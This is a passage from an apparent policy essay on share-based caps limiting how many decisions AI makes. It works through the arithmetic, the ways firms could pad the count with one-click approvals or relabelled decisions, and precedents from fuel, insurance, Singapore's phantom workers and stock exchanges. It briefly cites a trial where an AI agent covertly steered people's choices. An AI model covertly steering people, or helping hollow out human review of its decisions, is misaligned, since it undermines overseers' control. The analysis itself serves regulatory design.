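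Cen and Raghavan's argument also gives a reason to doubt how individual the new prices are. In their view, a model that works well on average will fit some people badly, so anyone who relies on it should consider whether the person concerned is an exception, and take more care when the possible harm is greater. A shop could use AI to charge 1,000 different prices by applying patterns from past customers, without considering whether any customer is an exception. The number of different prices therefore does not measure how much consideration any customer received.

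### Reading frequency and share together

If people can't agree on which individual decisions are new, the overall pattern may still help. Breunig's *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* uses a comparison with online shopping to argue that if people delegate to AI more often while AI's share stays flat, they must be doing more in total.

A little algebra shows why the combination is useful. Let *A* be the number of AI decisions, *H* the number of human decisions and *s* AI's share, so that *s* = *A*/(*A* + *H*). Rearranging gives

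*H* = *A*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

Together, AI's frequency and share therefore give the number of decisions people still make, which the share alone does not. The table starts with people and AI making 100 decisions each and shows four ways AI's frequency could rise.

| | AI decisions | Human decisions | AI's share | What the figures suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% | – |
| Both double | 200 | 200 | 50% | More activity all round |
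| AI adds 100 | 200 | 100 | 67% | Additions |
| AI takes over 50 | 150 | 50 | 75% | Replacement |
| AI takes over 50 and adds 50 | 200 | 50 | 80% | Half of each |

The share stays flat only when both double. It rises in the other three cases, so an analyst who wants to detect additions has to work out the number of human decisions and check whether it has fallen.

Even then, the figures don't show what would have happened without the additional AI, as with the refund office that bought software instead of hiring. Suppose an organisation's AI decisions double from 100 to 200 while its total decisions double from 200 to 400. If it would have faced all 400 decisions anyway, AI made 100 decisions that people would otherwise have made, even though its share stayed at 50%.

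Frequency is easier to interpret in online shopping, where each purchase is a distinct event with a receipt. When software replans delivery routes twice as often, the frequency of decisions doubles, but this doesn't necessarily lead to new activity.

The two figures also don't measure how closely people supervise the AI. Breunig distinguishes between avoiding AI for a task, supervising its work carefully and trusting it to finish alone, and recommends tracking this separately. An office's staff might check every AI recommendation in January and accept them all unread by June. If AI handles the same number of cases throughout, neither frequency nor share will change. Heavy delegation doesn't always reflect well-founded trust. Breunig notes that novice programmers may hand over nearly everything because they can't supervise the AI, and suggests watching what experts delegate instead.

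The test can't settle the argument about divided rules either. The grocery chain's managers set 1,000 list prices a month both before and after an AI begins setting 300,000 prices of its own. Because the number of human decisions doesn't change, the test counts all of the AI's prices as additions. It would give the same result if the AI ignored the list prices and no customer ever paid them.

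## The arithmetic of a share-based cap

AI's share of decisions can be very different from the fraction of their decisions that people have lost. Suppose people would make *h*₀ decisions in some period if there were no AI. AI makes Δ decisions, and a fraction ρ of those are replacements. People therefore lose ρΔ decisions and keep *h*₀ − ρΔ. Adding AI's Δ decisions gives a total of *h*₀ + (1 − ρ)Δ, so AI's share is

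*s* = Δ / (*h*₀ + (1 − ρ)Δ).

The human loss, meaning the fraction of people's decisions that AI has taken, is

*L* = ρΔ / *h*₀.

If every AI decision replaces a human one, the total stays at *h*₀ and AI's share equals the fraction of their decisions that people have lost. A share of 50% can mean that people have lost half their decisions (ρ = 1) or none of them (ρ = 0), as in the refund office.

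Combining the two formulas gives the loss for any share and displacement rate:

*L* = ρ*s* / (1 − *s*(1 − ρ)).

| AI's share | Loss if ρ = 0 | Loss if ρ = 0.01 | Loss if ρ = 0.1 | Loss if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 99% | 0% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

When AI's share is 50%, it hardly matters whether ρ is zero or 0.01. At 99%, people have lost no decisions if ρ is zero, but about half of them if ρ is 0.01. The larger AI's share becomes, the more precisely we need to know ρ, which is hard to estimate even roughly.

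Energy researchers have estimated a similar rate for clean power, which can replace fossil fuels or add to total energy use. *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (York, 2012) found that over 50 years, in most countries, each unit of non-fossil energy displaced on average less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. For electricity, the figure was less than a tenth. If a country used only fossil energy, 100 units of it, and added 100 units of clean energy at a displacement rate of one quarter, clean energy's share would reach 57%, but fossil use would fall by only 25%.

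*Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* (Sikirica, 2024) also found only partial displacement worldwide, using data on 146 countries from 1960 to 2021. The displacement rate was higher on average in countries in the middle of the global economic hierarchy than in those at the top. Displacement rates for AI may also vary between industries, so a regulator couldn't safely apply an estimate from one industry to another.

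### A retailer with a million new prices

Suppose a retailer's managers make 1,000 pricing decisions a month. The retailer then has AI set 1,000,000 prices that nobody set before, while the managers keep making their 1,000 decisions. Later, AI takes over 900 of the managers' decisions.

| | Human decisions | AI decisions | AI's share | Human loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
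| AI adds 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.90% | 0% |
| AI also takes 900 | 100 | 1,000,900 | 99.99% | 90% |

The managers lose 90% of their decisions in the last step, but AI's share rises by only 0.09 percentage points. If AI had taken the same 900 decisions without adding any, its share would have risen from zero to 90%. Moving one decision from a person to AI raises AI's share by one divided by the total number of decisions, so the more decisions AI adds, the less each replacement raises its share.

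The displacement rate alone doesn't show the effect on the managers either. It ends at 0.09%, because only 900 of the AI's 1,000,900 decisions replace human ones. To see the effect, a regulator would need the number of human decisions, or both the displacement rate and the number of AI decisions.

Reporting a ratio would make the change more visible. The retailer's AI makes 1,000 decisions for each human one before the takeover and about 10,000 after. But the ratio would also reach 10,000 if the AI set another nine million prices and the managers kept all their decisions, so the ratio is as ambiguous as the share.

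*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* gives its highest mark for automation above 55%, a level the retailer passes once AI has set 1,223 new prices. The mark would not change as AI's share rose to 99.90% and then to 99.99%.

Pistillo and colleagues think that measures comparing human and AI work at AI companies have already reached this point or soon will. Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The company ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, generating 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. With that much AI output, a large change in the researchers' own work would barely alter any ratio between the two.

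### Using the growth of the total

If we know how much the total has grown, we can calculate the loss without knowing ρ. Let *G* be the new total divided by *h*₀. People make a fraction 1 − *s* of the new total, so

*L* = 1 − (1 − *s*)*G*.

Code provides a real example, although the figures are for lines written rather than decisions made. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. In that year's second quarter, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, when AI wrote very little of it.

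With a share of exactly 80%, human-written code per engineer would have risen to 1.6 times its 2024 level, because 20% of eight is 1.6. At 87.5% it would have stayed the same, and at 95% it would have fallen by 60%. "More than 80%" is therefore consistent with a rise, no change or a fall. Engineers probably wrote less by hand, since Anthropic describes them as directing and reviewing Claude's code rather than typing their own, and one employee had written no code for about five months.

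This calculation assumes that engineers would have written the 2024 amount without AI. That is reasonable here because output per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024. The same assumption would be wrong in the refund office where requests doubled. The formula would give a loss of zero there, although AI made 100 decisions that new hires would otherwise have made.

The result also depends on AI and people writing equally compact code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the central estimate was that ten of the developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude uses 1.8 times as many lines as people would for the same work, correcting for this lowers an 80% share to 69%, even though the amount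 of code people wrote hasn't changed.

### What a cap permits

Write *a* for the number of AI decisions and *h* for the number of human ones. A share-based cap of *c* requires that

*a* / (*a* + *h*) ≤ *c*.

Multiplying both sides by *a* + *h* and collecting the terms in *a* gives *a*(1 − *c*) ≤ *ch*, or

*a* ≤ *kh*, where *k* = *c* / (1 − *c*).

The cap therefore allows at most *k* AI decisions for each human decision. The table shows how many AI decisions the retailer may make for every 1,000 decisions its managers make.

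| Cap | AI decisions allowed per human decision (*k*) | Limit with 1,000 human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 250 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 99,000 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999,000 |

Even the 99.9% cap would stop the retailer from setting all its million new prices.

Nobody appears to have published this formula for AI decisions, but Singapore's government uses it to limit migrant workers. The Ministry of Manpower's *Foreign worker quota and levy requirements* defines the ceiling as a share of a company's total workforce. The ministry's 2026 guide for employers, *How to calculate your quota and levy bill*, converts that share into a number of migrant workers per local employee. Construction companies, with a ceiling of 83.3%, may employ five migrant workers for each local one, and manufacturers, with a ceiling of 60%, may employ 1.5.

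Small changes to a high ceiling have large effects on the ratio it allows. The Ministry of Manpower's *Supporting Industry Transformation In The Construction and Process Sectors* explains that the construction ceiling fell from 87.5% to 83.3% in 2024. This cut of about four percentage points reduced the number of migrant workers allowed per local employee from seven to five, or by 29%. The same cut to a 50% ceiling would have reduced that number by about 15%. Similarly, raising a cap on AI's share of decisions from 99% to 99.9% would allow about ten times as many AI decisions per human decision.

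The limit also rises and falls with the number of local employees. In the guide's example, a food factory with 25 local employees may have 37 migrant workers. If the owner transfers five of the local employees to a new café, the factory's limit falls to 30. In the same way, a company that takes decisions away from people reduces the number it may give to AI.

### The protection a cap gives

Because of this, a replacement uses *k* + 1 times as much of the allowance as an addition does. Both add one AI decision, but a replacement also removes a human decision, which had allowed *k* AI decisions. That is twice as much under a 50% cap and ten times as much under a 90% cap. With a 90% cap, the retailer could have AI add 9,000 prices or take over 900 of the managers' decisions.

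A share-based cap also limits the human loss. In the formula for *L*, the loss is greatest when ρ = 1, when it equals AI's share. If that share can't exceed 50%, people can't lose more than half the decisions they would otherwise have made. This limit holds even if nobody knows ρ.

One of the guarantee's two conditions is that each AI decision replaces at most one human decision. Suppose a manager decides 1,000 discount requests a month, and AI then chooses a single discount policy that settles 900 of them. AI has made one decision and the manager still makes 100, so the total shrinks to 101 and AI's share is about 1%, even though the manager has lost 90% of the decisions.

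The other condition is that the count of human decisions includes only those people would have made without AI. If it also includes new ones, people can lose far more decisions to AI than the cap appears to allow.

### Which decisions a cap stops

Often the number of human decisions can't usefully grow. The retailer's managers, for instance, have only so many products to price. In that case, *kh* can't exceed *kh*₀, so the share-based cap works like an absolute cap and limits added AI decisions no matter how little harm they do.

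Suppose a company's staff make 2,000 decisions a day and its spam filter classifies 50,000 messages. A 50% cap on AI's share of decisions would let the filter classify only 2,000 of those messages. A few of the filter's decisions replace human ones, since staff would otherwise delete some of the spam by hand, but hardly anyone would want to go back to doing that.

To allow the filter, a regulator would have to raise the cap to about 96.2%. But that cap would also let a company with 2,000 human decisions and no spam filter give 1,923 of them to AI. A cap high enough to allow harmless additions therefore does little to protect human decisions at a company that adds none.

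Companies under a tight cap would also have a reason to drop additions before replacements. The claims office described earlier saves $1.99 on each of the 1,000 larger claims that AI takes over from staff, but gains only nine cents on each of the 9,000 small claims that AI examines. Without a cap, the office would have AI do both.

| Cap | If the office uses it all for replacements | If the office uses it all for additions |
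|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 claims, saving $995 | 1,000 claims, gaining $90 |
| 90% | 900 claims, saving $1,791 | 9,000 claims, gaining $810 |

Under either cap, the office does best to use its whole allowance on replacements and keep paying small claims without reviewing them. Additions become the better use only if the cap is above about 95.5%. Below that level, the cap prevents the office from replacing all its staff's decisions, but it also leads the office to forgo additions, which would take no decisions away from staff.

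Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, reach a similar result with a model of companies that assign each task to people or AI, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. If companies must give people a minimum share of the work and AI is cheaper, the human share falls to exactly that minimum. Companies would therefore tend to use AI right up to a cap.

A company-wide cap also lets the company choose where people still make decisions. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has ten research projects with 100 decisions each. AI makes 20 decisions in each of nine projects and all 100 in the tenth. Its overall share is 28%, so the company meets a 30% cap even though people make no decisions in the tenth project.

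### How added human decisions hide delegation

Adding AI decisions to the total always raises AI's share, as long as people make any decisions at all. Each new AI decision adds one to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which brings it closer to one. A company therefore could not hide how much it delegates by adding masses of trivial AI decisions.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* describes this effect in software. In late 2025 the AI safety organisation estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, but closer to 90% of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that people run once and discard. If people and AI each write 50 lines of the main code, another 400 lines of AI scripts raise AI's share from 50% to 90%. Redwood Research points out that AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value, which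 raises AI's share while adding little to output.

To lower AI's share, a company has to add decisions that count as human. Suppose AI makes 700 decisions and people make 300. AI's share is 70%, which breaches a 50% cap. The company then has staff approve 1,000 routine items with one click each and counts every click as a human decision, which lowers AI's share to 35%.

| | AI decisions | Human decisions | AI's share |
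|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Add 1,000 AI decisions | 1,700 | 300 | 85% |
| Add 1,000 one-click approvals | 700 | 1,300 | 35% |

The company now complies easily, although AI makes the same 700 decisions as before. If people used to make all 1,000 of the original decisions, they have lost 70% of them, but the company records more human decisions than ever. It needed only 400 clicks to get down to 50%, which would take about 13 minutes at two seconds each.

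Even the retailer could meet a 50% cap by having people make more decisions with a click. With 1,000,000 prices set by AI and 1,000 set by people, it would need 999,000 more human decisions a month. At two seconds each, these would take 555 hours a month, about the work of three and a half full-time employees. At $30 an hour, they would cost under $17,000 a month.

A company could meet the cap with fewer clicks if each decision were credited to whoever makes the final choice, because approving an AI decision would then move it from AI's count to the approver's. In the example with 700 AI decisions, staff would need to approve only 200 to bring AI's share down to 50%.

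*Atria Dawn* shows how much this way of counting can understate differences. AI's share of proposals was more than three times as high for methods and parameters as for the goals of a project, but its share of final decisions stayed between 6.1% and 9.2%. The counts can't settle whether people exercised real judgment when they chose among the proposals. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the agent's influence, but it is a reason not to assume that approval reflects independent judgment.

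Even genuine new human decisions lower AI's share. At Roblox, for example, automated moderation leads to appeals, which people decide. Under a cap, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on an appeal counts the same as a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading, because each adds one human decision. Experience with other caps on ratios can help show whether companies would pad the count deliberately.

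### Counting only high-stakes AI decisions

A regulator might try to exempt harmless additions by counting only AI's high-stakes decisions towards the cap. If the regulator still divides by all decisions, adding low-stakes ones becomes another way to dilute the share.

Suppose a company makes 100 high-stakes decisions and 900 routine ones each month. AI makes 80 of the high-stakes decisions, and people make all the others. AI's high-stakes decisions are then 8% of the 1,000 total, which is within a 10% cap. If AI also begins making 9,000 additional routine decisions a month, the total rises to 10,000 and that share falls to 0.8%.

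| AI's high-stakes decisions | All decisions | Measured share | AI's share of high-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 8% | 80% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 80% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100% |

In the last row, AI has taken every high-stakes decision, and the company is still far below the cap. Here, added AI decisions hide delegation because they increase the denominator but not the numerator. An ordinary share doesn't have this flaw, and neither does the measure Kulveit and colleagues suggest, which compares the major decisions AI makes with all major decisions.

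Such a mismatch could easily arise in programming with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Suppose a session has 10 planning decisions, of which Claude makes three, and 90 execution decisions. Claude's planning decisions are 3% of the total. If the number of execution decisions doubles, that figure falls to 1.6%, although Claude still makes three of the 10 planning decisions.

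Anthropic also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If more work means more execution decisions, an expert would appear to delegate a smaller share of the planning than a novice, even if Claude made the same number of planning decisions for both.

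## How firms have responded to caps on ratios

No jurisdiction is known to cap AI's share of decisions, so nobody has seen whether companies would pad the count of decisions with one-click approvals. But governments and stock exchanges have limited other ratios for years, including the carbon in each unit of fuel and the migrant share of a workforce, and economists and officials have recorded how companies respond.

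### Why a limit on a ratio rewards padding

A company can meet a cap on a ratio by shrinking the numerator or enlarging the denominator. The cap therefore acts as a tax on whatever counts in the numerator and a subsidy for whatever counts only in the denominator, though the government neither collects nor pays any money.

If AI's share is capped at *c*, a company that makes *a* AI decisions and *h* human ones has an unused allowance of *c*(*a* + *h*) − *a*. Each additional AI decision uses up 1 − *c* of that allowance, and each additional human decision adds *c*. If one more unit of allowance is worth λ to the company, the cap implicitly taxes each AI decision by λ(1 − *c*) and subsidizes each human decision by λ*c*.

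We can express the subsidy in money, because each human decision permits *k* more AI decisions. If the cap is stopping a company from adding AI decisions that would earn it 10 cents each, one more human decision is worth 10*k* cents to the company, whatever the decision is about.

| Cap on AI's share | Extra AI decisions allowed (*k*) | Value of one more human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.5 cents |
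| 50% | 1 | 10 cents |
| 90% | 9 | 90 cents |
| 99% | 99 | $9.90 |

A two-second click by someone who earns $30 an hour costs 1.7 cents, so padding would be profitable under every cap in the table. A company well within its cap has no reason to pad, because extra allowance is worth nothing to it.

### Fuel standards and total emissions

In 2007 California's governor ordered a low-carbon fuel standard, which limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuel that companies sell. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) shows that such a standard can raise total emissions. It in effect taxes fuels dirtier than the standard and subsidises cleaner ones, but the cleaner fuels still emit carbon.

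Suppose gasoline emits 10 units of carbon per unit of energy and ethanol emits 6. Companies sell 100 units of gasoline and 10 of ethanol, and the government then sets a standard of 9. The table shows two ways to comply.

| | Gasoline | Ethanol | Carbon per unit of energy | Total carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 100 | 10 | 9.6 | 1,060 |
| Companies mostly cut gasoline | 80 | 26.7 | 9.0 | 960 |
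| Companies mostly add ethanol | 90 | 30 | 9.0 | 1,080 |

Both responses meet the standard exactly, but emissions fall in one and rise in the other. The outcome depends on how strongly supply and demand for each fuel respond to its price. Emissions are more likely to rise if supply and demand respond more strongly for ethanol than for gasoline.

A lax standard also makes an increase more likely. The tax on each unit of fuel is proportional to how far its emissions exceed the standard, and the subsidy is proportional to how far they fall below it. With a standard of 9, the subsidy to ethanol is three times the tax on gasoline. With a standard of 7, the tax would be three times the subsidy. Caps on AI's share work the same way. Under a 90% cap, the subsidy to a human decision is nine times the tax on an AI decision.

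Emissions could in theory rise, but Holland and colleagues found this unlikely when they simulated a national standard for the United States. Emissions fell under a broad range of assumptions, and under one set a 10% cut in carbon intensity reduced emissions by 45%. The larger problem was cost, because the 10% cut cost between $307 and $2,272 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while a more efficient policy could have achieved the same reductions for between $60 and $868. The standard was expensive because it made companies sell more ethanol than buyers otherwise wanted, and because driving less did not help a company comply.

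Legal Planet's *Major Policy Attacks on California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard* (2018), a defence of the California rule, replies that critics mostly fault the rule for not being a uniform price on emissions. That is a fair point if no such price is available, and Holland and colleagues describe carbon taxes as politically infeasible at the time. But their more efficient policy is a slightly changed standard that divides today's emissions by a fixed amount of energy from the past.

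In the example, dividing by the original 110 units of energy turns a standard of 9 into a limit of 990 units of carbon. Selling more ethanol no longer raises the limit, so the intensity standard becomes an absolute cap. Regulators could do the same to a cap on AI's share by dividing AI decisions by the number of decisions the company made in some earlier year. The company could then no longer raise its limit on AI decisions by clicking "approve" a thousand times.

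One advantage of intensity limits over absolute caps is that they adjust when demand changes. Holland and colleagues recall that California's electricity crisis almost destroyed a regional emissions market, because critics argued that its rigid limits had helped push up power prices. An intensity limit permits more emissions when people need more energy. Similarly, during an epidemic, a share-based cap would let a hospital use AI more as its doctors made more decisions.

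The same reasoning applies to any rule that limits a rate when its real aim is an amount. Holland and colleagues give the example of a rule that a certain percentage of a school's pupils must pass an exam. Schools can raise the pass rate by having fewer weak pupils take the exam. In South Africa, pass rates in the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the number of passes fell slightly. In Florida, schools became more likely to classify low-performing pupils as disabled, which exempted them from the state's test.

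AI decisions would be even easier to reclassify than pupils. A company with 700 AI decisions and 300 human ones could call 400 of the AI decisions "processing steps" and leave them out of the count. Its AI share would fall from 70% to 50%, the same as if its staff had clicked through 400 additional decisions.

Padding is much harder with fuel than it would be with decisions. A company that wants to add ethanol to its total has to make it and find someone to burn it, and an inspector can measure how much it sold. A company that adds human decisions needs no customer. But the extra ethanol pollutes, while an extra click does damage only by allowing the company to hand human decisions over to AI.

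### The insurance spending rule

The evidence on fuel standards comes from theory and simulation, but American health insurance provides evidence of what companies actually did. Since 2011, federal law has required insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small groups on medical claims, and at least 85% of premiums from large groups. An insurer that collects $100 from individual customers and spends $79 on their claims must refund $1. Lawmakers hoped the rule would lower premiums.

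The rule limits overheads and profit to 20% of premiums, but not in dollars. It also removes an insurer's reason to economise. If the insurer in the example lets its claims rise from $79 to $80, it keeps the same $20 as before, and the extra dollar comes out of its customers' rebate. If it keeps claims at $79, perhaps by bargaining with hospitals, it pays for that work itself while the dollar saved goes to its customers.

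Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, tested whether insurers responded to this incentive. They used annual accounts from 2005 to 2013 for each insurer in each state and type of market. They compared insurers that had spent less than the required share before the law with insurers that already complied, and measured how the gap between the groups changed once the rule took effect. They stopped at 2013 because much larger changes to health insurance began in 2014.

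Insurers that had been below the minimum raised their claims spending by about as much as they needed to reach it. Claims rose by 7% in the individual market and by an estimated 2% in the group market, though the second figure is imprecise. Premiums did not fall. Cicala and colleagues found that administrative spending changed far too little for the increase to be merely administrative costs relabelled as claims.

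The comparison shows how low-spending insurers changed relative to high-spending ones, so it would miss any effect the rule had on both. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the extra spending had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket.

Meanwhile, insurers' ratios improved. The share of people with individual cover whose insurer was below the 80% minimum fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% by 2013. The federal agency in charge cited the higher ratios as a success and estimated customers' savings by applying the old ratios to current claims. Suppose an insurer used to collect $100 and spend $75 on claims, and now collects $100 and spends $80. At the old ratio of 75%, claims of $80 would imply a premium of $106.67, so the agency would calculate a saving of $6.67 even though customers still pay $100.

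A regulator could make the same mistake with the company whose 400 clicks cut AI's share from 70% to 50%. If the regulator assumed that the total was still 1,000 decisions, it would conclude that people had taken back 200 of them from AI, even though AI was still making the same 700.

Most of the insurers' extra claims were probably genuine, which makes this kind of padding hard to punish. An auditor can check that an insurer paid a hospital bill but can't easily show that the insurer would have negotiated a lower bill without the rule. Companies could likewise respond to a cap on AI's share of decisions by giving people real but unimportant ones, such as choosing between two near-identical stock photographs, without falsifying any records.

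Insurance regulators at least count in dollars, which are all the same size, unlike decisions. Extra spending on claims also has to go to someone, usually a patient, doctor or hospital, while extra clicks may benefit nobody.

Enforcement also mattered. Before the federal rule, 29 states had their own minimum ratios. In states that set theirs at 75% or higher for individual policies, more than 40% of the cover sold in 2010 still fell short. State officials had approved premiums based on insurers' forecast ratios but had not penalised insurers whose actual ratios were lower. A company's forecast of AI's share of its decisions would be no more reliable than those forecasts.

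### Singapore's phantom workers

Singapore lets a company hire a set number of migrant workers for each local employee, and some employers have responded by declaring "phantom workers", local employees who do no work for the company. The CPF Board's *Phantom workers and the risk of unknown CPF contributions* (2025) explains that the employer typically pays them no salary and only contributes to their accounts in the Central Provident Fund, the compulsory savings scheme. These contributions can reach 37% of the declared salary. The government uses contribution records to count local employees, so the payments are enough to make a job appear real.

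This arrangement is much cheaper than employing someone. Under the Ministry of Manpower's 2026 rules, a local employee counts in full if they earn at least S$1,800 a month. At the highest contribution rate, a phantom worker on that salary costs S$666 a month. The last column of the table divides this cost by the number of migrant workers the phantom lets the firm hire. The result excludes wages and the monthly levy that employers pay for each migrant worker.

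| Sector | Migrant workers allowed per local employee | Monthly cost of the phantom per migrant worker |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 5 | S$133 |
| Marine shipyards | 3 | S$222 |
| Manufacturing | 1.5 | S$444 |
| Services | 0.54 | S$1,237 |

According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Local Qualifying Salary*, the minimum salary is meant to stop companies from padding their headcount with locals on token salaries to gain access to foreign workers. The ministry also averages the local headcount over three months, which makes a brief burst of hiring less useful, and counts each local towards the quotas of at most two companies.

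Officials have pursued employers over phantom workers since at least 2010. Tan (2022), in *Written Answer by Minister for Manpower Dr Tan See Leng to PQ*, told parliament that courts dealt with about six employers a year from 2010 to 2012 and jailed some for up to a year and 10 months. In November 2012 the government replaced prosecution with financial penalties to act faster. It then penalised about nine employers a year until 2021.

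*Reports on and Penalties for Employers Who Make CPF Contributions*, a parliamentary exchange published by Giam (2022), gives figures for 2015 to 2021. The ministry received about 660 reports a year and penalised 11 employers a year, or one for every 60 reports. The median penalty was S$15,000, which is less than two years of contributions for one phantom worker at 2026 rates.

Giam, an opposition member, suspected that many offences went undetected because migrant workers who report an employer risk losing their permits. The minister of state, Gan Siow Huang, replied that complainants often lack the full facts. For example, someone who sees a shop staffed entirely by foreigners may not know that locals work in the back office. A later count partly supports both of them. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Reports of employers who hire phantom workers* (2023) says that officials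 received about 2,000 reports between 2021 and June 2023 and found about 10% of them, some 200, substantiated and serious enough to investigate further. As with appeals against content moderation, these figures do not show how many cases went unreported.

Penalties have since become heavier. An employer can now face a penalty of up to S$20,000 for each work pass application that relied on an inflated quota, and a ban on hiring foreign workers, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Detecting and enforcing against phantom worker offences* (2026). But the practice continues. In July 2026, officials arrested 14 people in a case involving 139 suspected phantom workers, according to the Ministry's *Suspected Criminal Syndicate Believed to be Involved in Employment-Related Offences* (2026). If each of the 139 counted in full toward the quota, they would have made room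 for 695 migrant workers in construction or 74 in services.

Singapore is the closest precedent for one-click approvals, because employers there raised the total by listing phantom workers who did none of the work the rule was meant to protect. But a phantom worker is far easier to expose than an empty approval. The employer needs a real person's identity and must make a payment every month, and an inspector can arrive unannounced and ask to meet the worker. An employee who clicks "approve" is real and at work, so an auditor would have to prove that they clicked without thinking. Timestamps would help catch anyone who approved 1,000 items at two seconds each, though staff could learn to wait before clicking.

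Approvals are also much cheaper. Under a cap of 83.3%, the same as Singapore's ceiling for construction, a one-click approval costing 1.7 cents would allow five AI decisions, adding about a third of a cent to each. If employers have risked prison to save part of a salary, some companies would surely risk an accusation of careless reviewing to save much more.

### Orders and trades on stock exchanges

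Stock exchanges have had to deal with software that greatly increases the number of decisions. A high-frequency trader's software places an order to buy or sell, then changes or cancels it a fraction of a second later as prices move. Most of these orders never lead to a trade, but everyone else's computers have to process them. Some traders also flood an exchange with orders to slow or mislead their rivals. Many exchanges therefore limit the number of orders a trader may send for each trade, or charge for the excess.

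The ratio here divides the software's orders by its completed trades, so the limit rewards extra trades. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) describes a fee that the Oslo Stock Exchange introduced in September 2012. Traders paid 0.05 kroner for each order message above 70 per trade in a month, so one more trade could save them up to 3.50 kroner. The exchange anticipated that traders might pad their trade counts. To stop them from splitting one trade into many, it counted an order once however many transactions it took to fill. It also ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner in total, so nobody could improve their ratio by buying a single cheap share.

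When calculating the numerator, the exchange also left out orders that stayed in place for more than a second and order changes that offered other traders a better price, because both make it easier for everyone to trade.

Traders seem to have responded to the fee, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at 64 cases in which a trader had sent more than 50 orders per trade in a particular stock in May 2012. By September the ratio in those cases had fallen by an average of 36%. Where the ratio had been below 50, it rose by an average of 54%. Some of both changes would probably have happened anyway, since an unusually high or low month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The ratio fell further in stocks that the fee was likely to affect than in stocks that it wasn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jørgensen and colleagues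 found no significant harm to the market, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices and the quantity of shares on offer.

Italy's exchange had introduced a cruder fee that April. It charged traders who sent more than 100 orders per trade in a day, with no exception for useful orders. Economists disagree about how much harm it did. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, found that the number of shares on offer at quoted prices collapsed in the most heavily traded stocks, and that trades moved prices more than before. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions. A cap on AI's share of decisions would resemble Italy's fee if it made no exception for spam filters.

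The period and scope of the count also matter. *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality*, an earlier Government Office for Science study by Friederich and Payne, points out that a limit weakens as the period gets longer, because traders can make up for a burst of orders on quieter days. Italy also added up each firm's orders across more than 250 stocks, so light activity in most stocks could offset heavy activity in one. The same can happen under a company-wide cap on AI's share.

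European Union law requires trading venues to set a maximum ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (European Commission, 2017) requires venues to calculate each trader's ratio for each financial instrument at least once per trading session, both by number and by volume. A trader who exceeds the maximum on either measure is in breach. Making many tiny trades would lower the ratio by number but have little effect on the ratio by volume.

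The regulation has a three-page annex on how to count orders. Placing an ordinary order counts as one, and changing it counts as two, because a change is treated as a cancellation and a new order. Changing a two-sided quote, which offers both to buy and to sell, counts as four. But a "pegged" order, whose price automatically follows the market, counts as one however often its price moves. A trader can therefore replace hundreds of messages with one pegged order and get much the same result, just as AI can settle 900 discount requests by choosing a single policy.

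There is little evidence on whether the EU's ratio cap has improved markets. According to Harneys' *ESMA’s MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading*, a review by the EU's markets regulator found no fundamental problems with the EU's algorithmic trading rules as a whole, but that finding covers many rules, not the cap alone.

Exchanges also have two advantages that a regulator of AI decisions would lack. First, a trade needs another party willing to put up money, so traders can't produce trades at will as a company can produce approvals. Second, every order passes through the exchange's own computers, which record its price and how long it lasted, so the exchange doesn't rely on traders to report their own numbers. A company makes its decisions, human and AI, inside its own systems and would usually count them itself.

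## Shares adjusted for growth by fixed lists, weights and thresholds

A regulator could keep a share-based cap but count only decisions that existed on a chosen date, give more weight to decisions with more at stake, or leave out decisions too small to matter. The table shows the result of each method for the retailer whose AI adds a million prices and then takes over 900 of the managers' 1,000 decisions. The assumed stakes are $500 for each of the managers' decisions and 20 cents for each decision the AI adds.

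| What the regulator counts | AI's share after the additions | AI's share after the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision equally | 99.90% | 99.99% |
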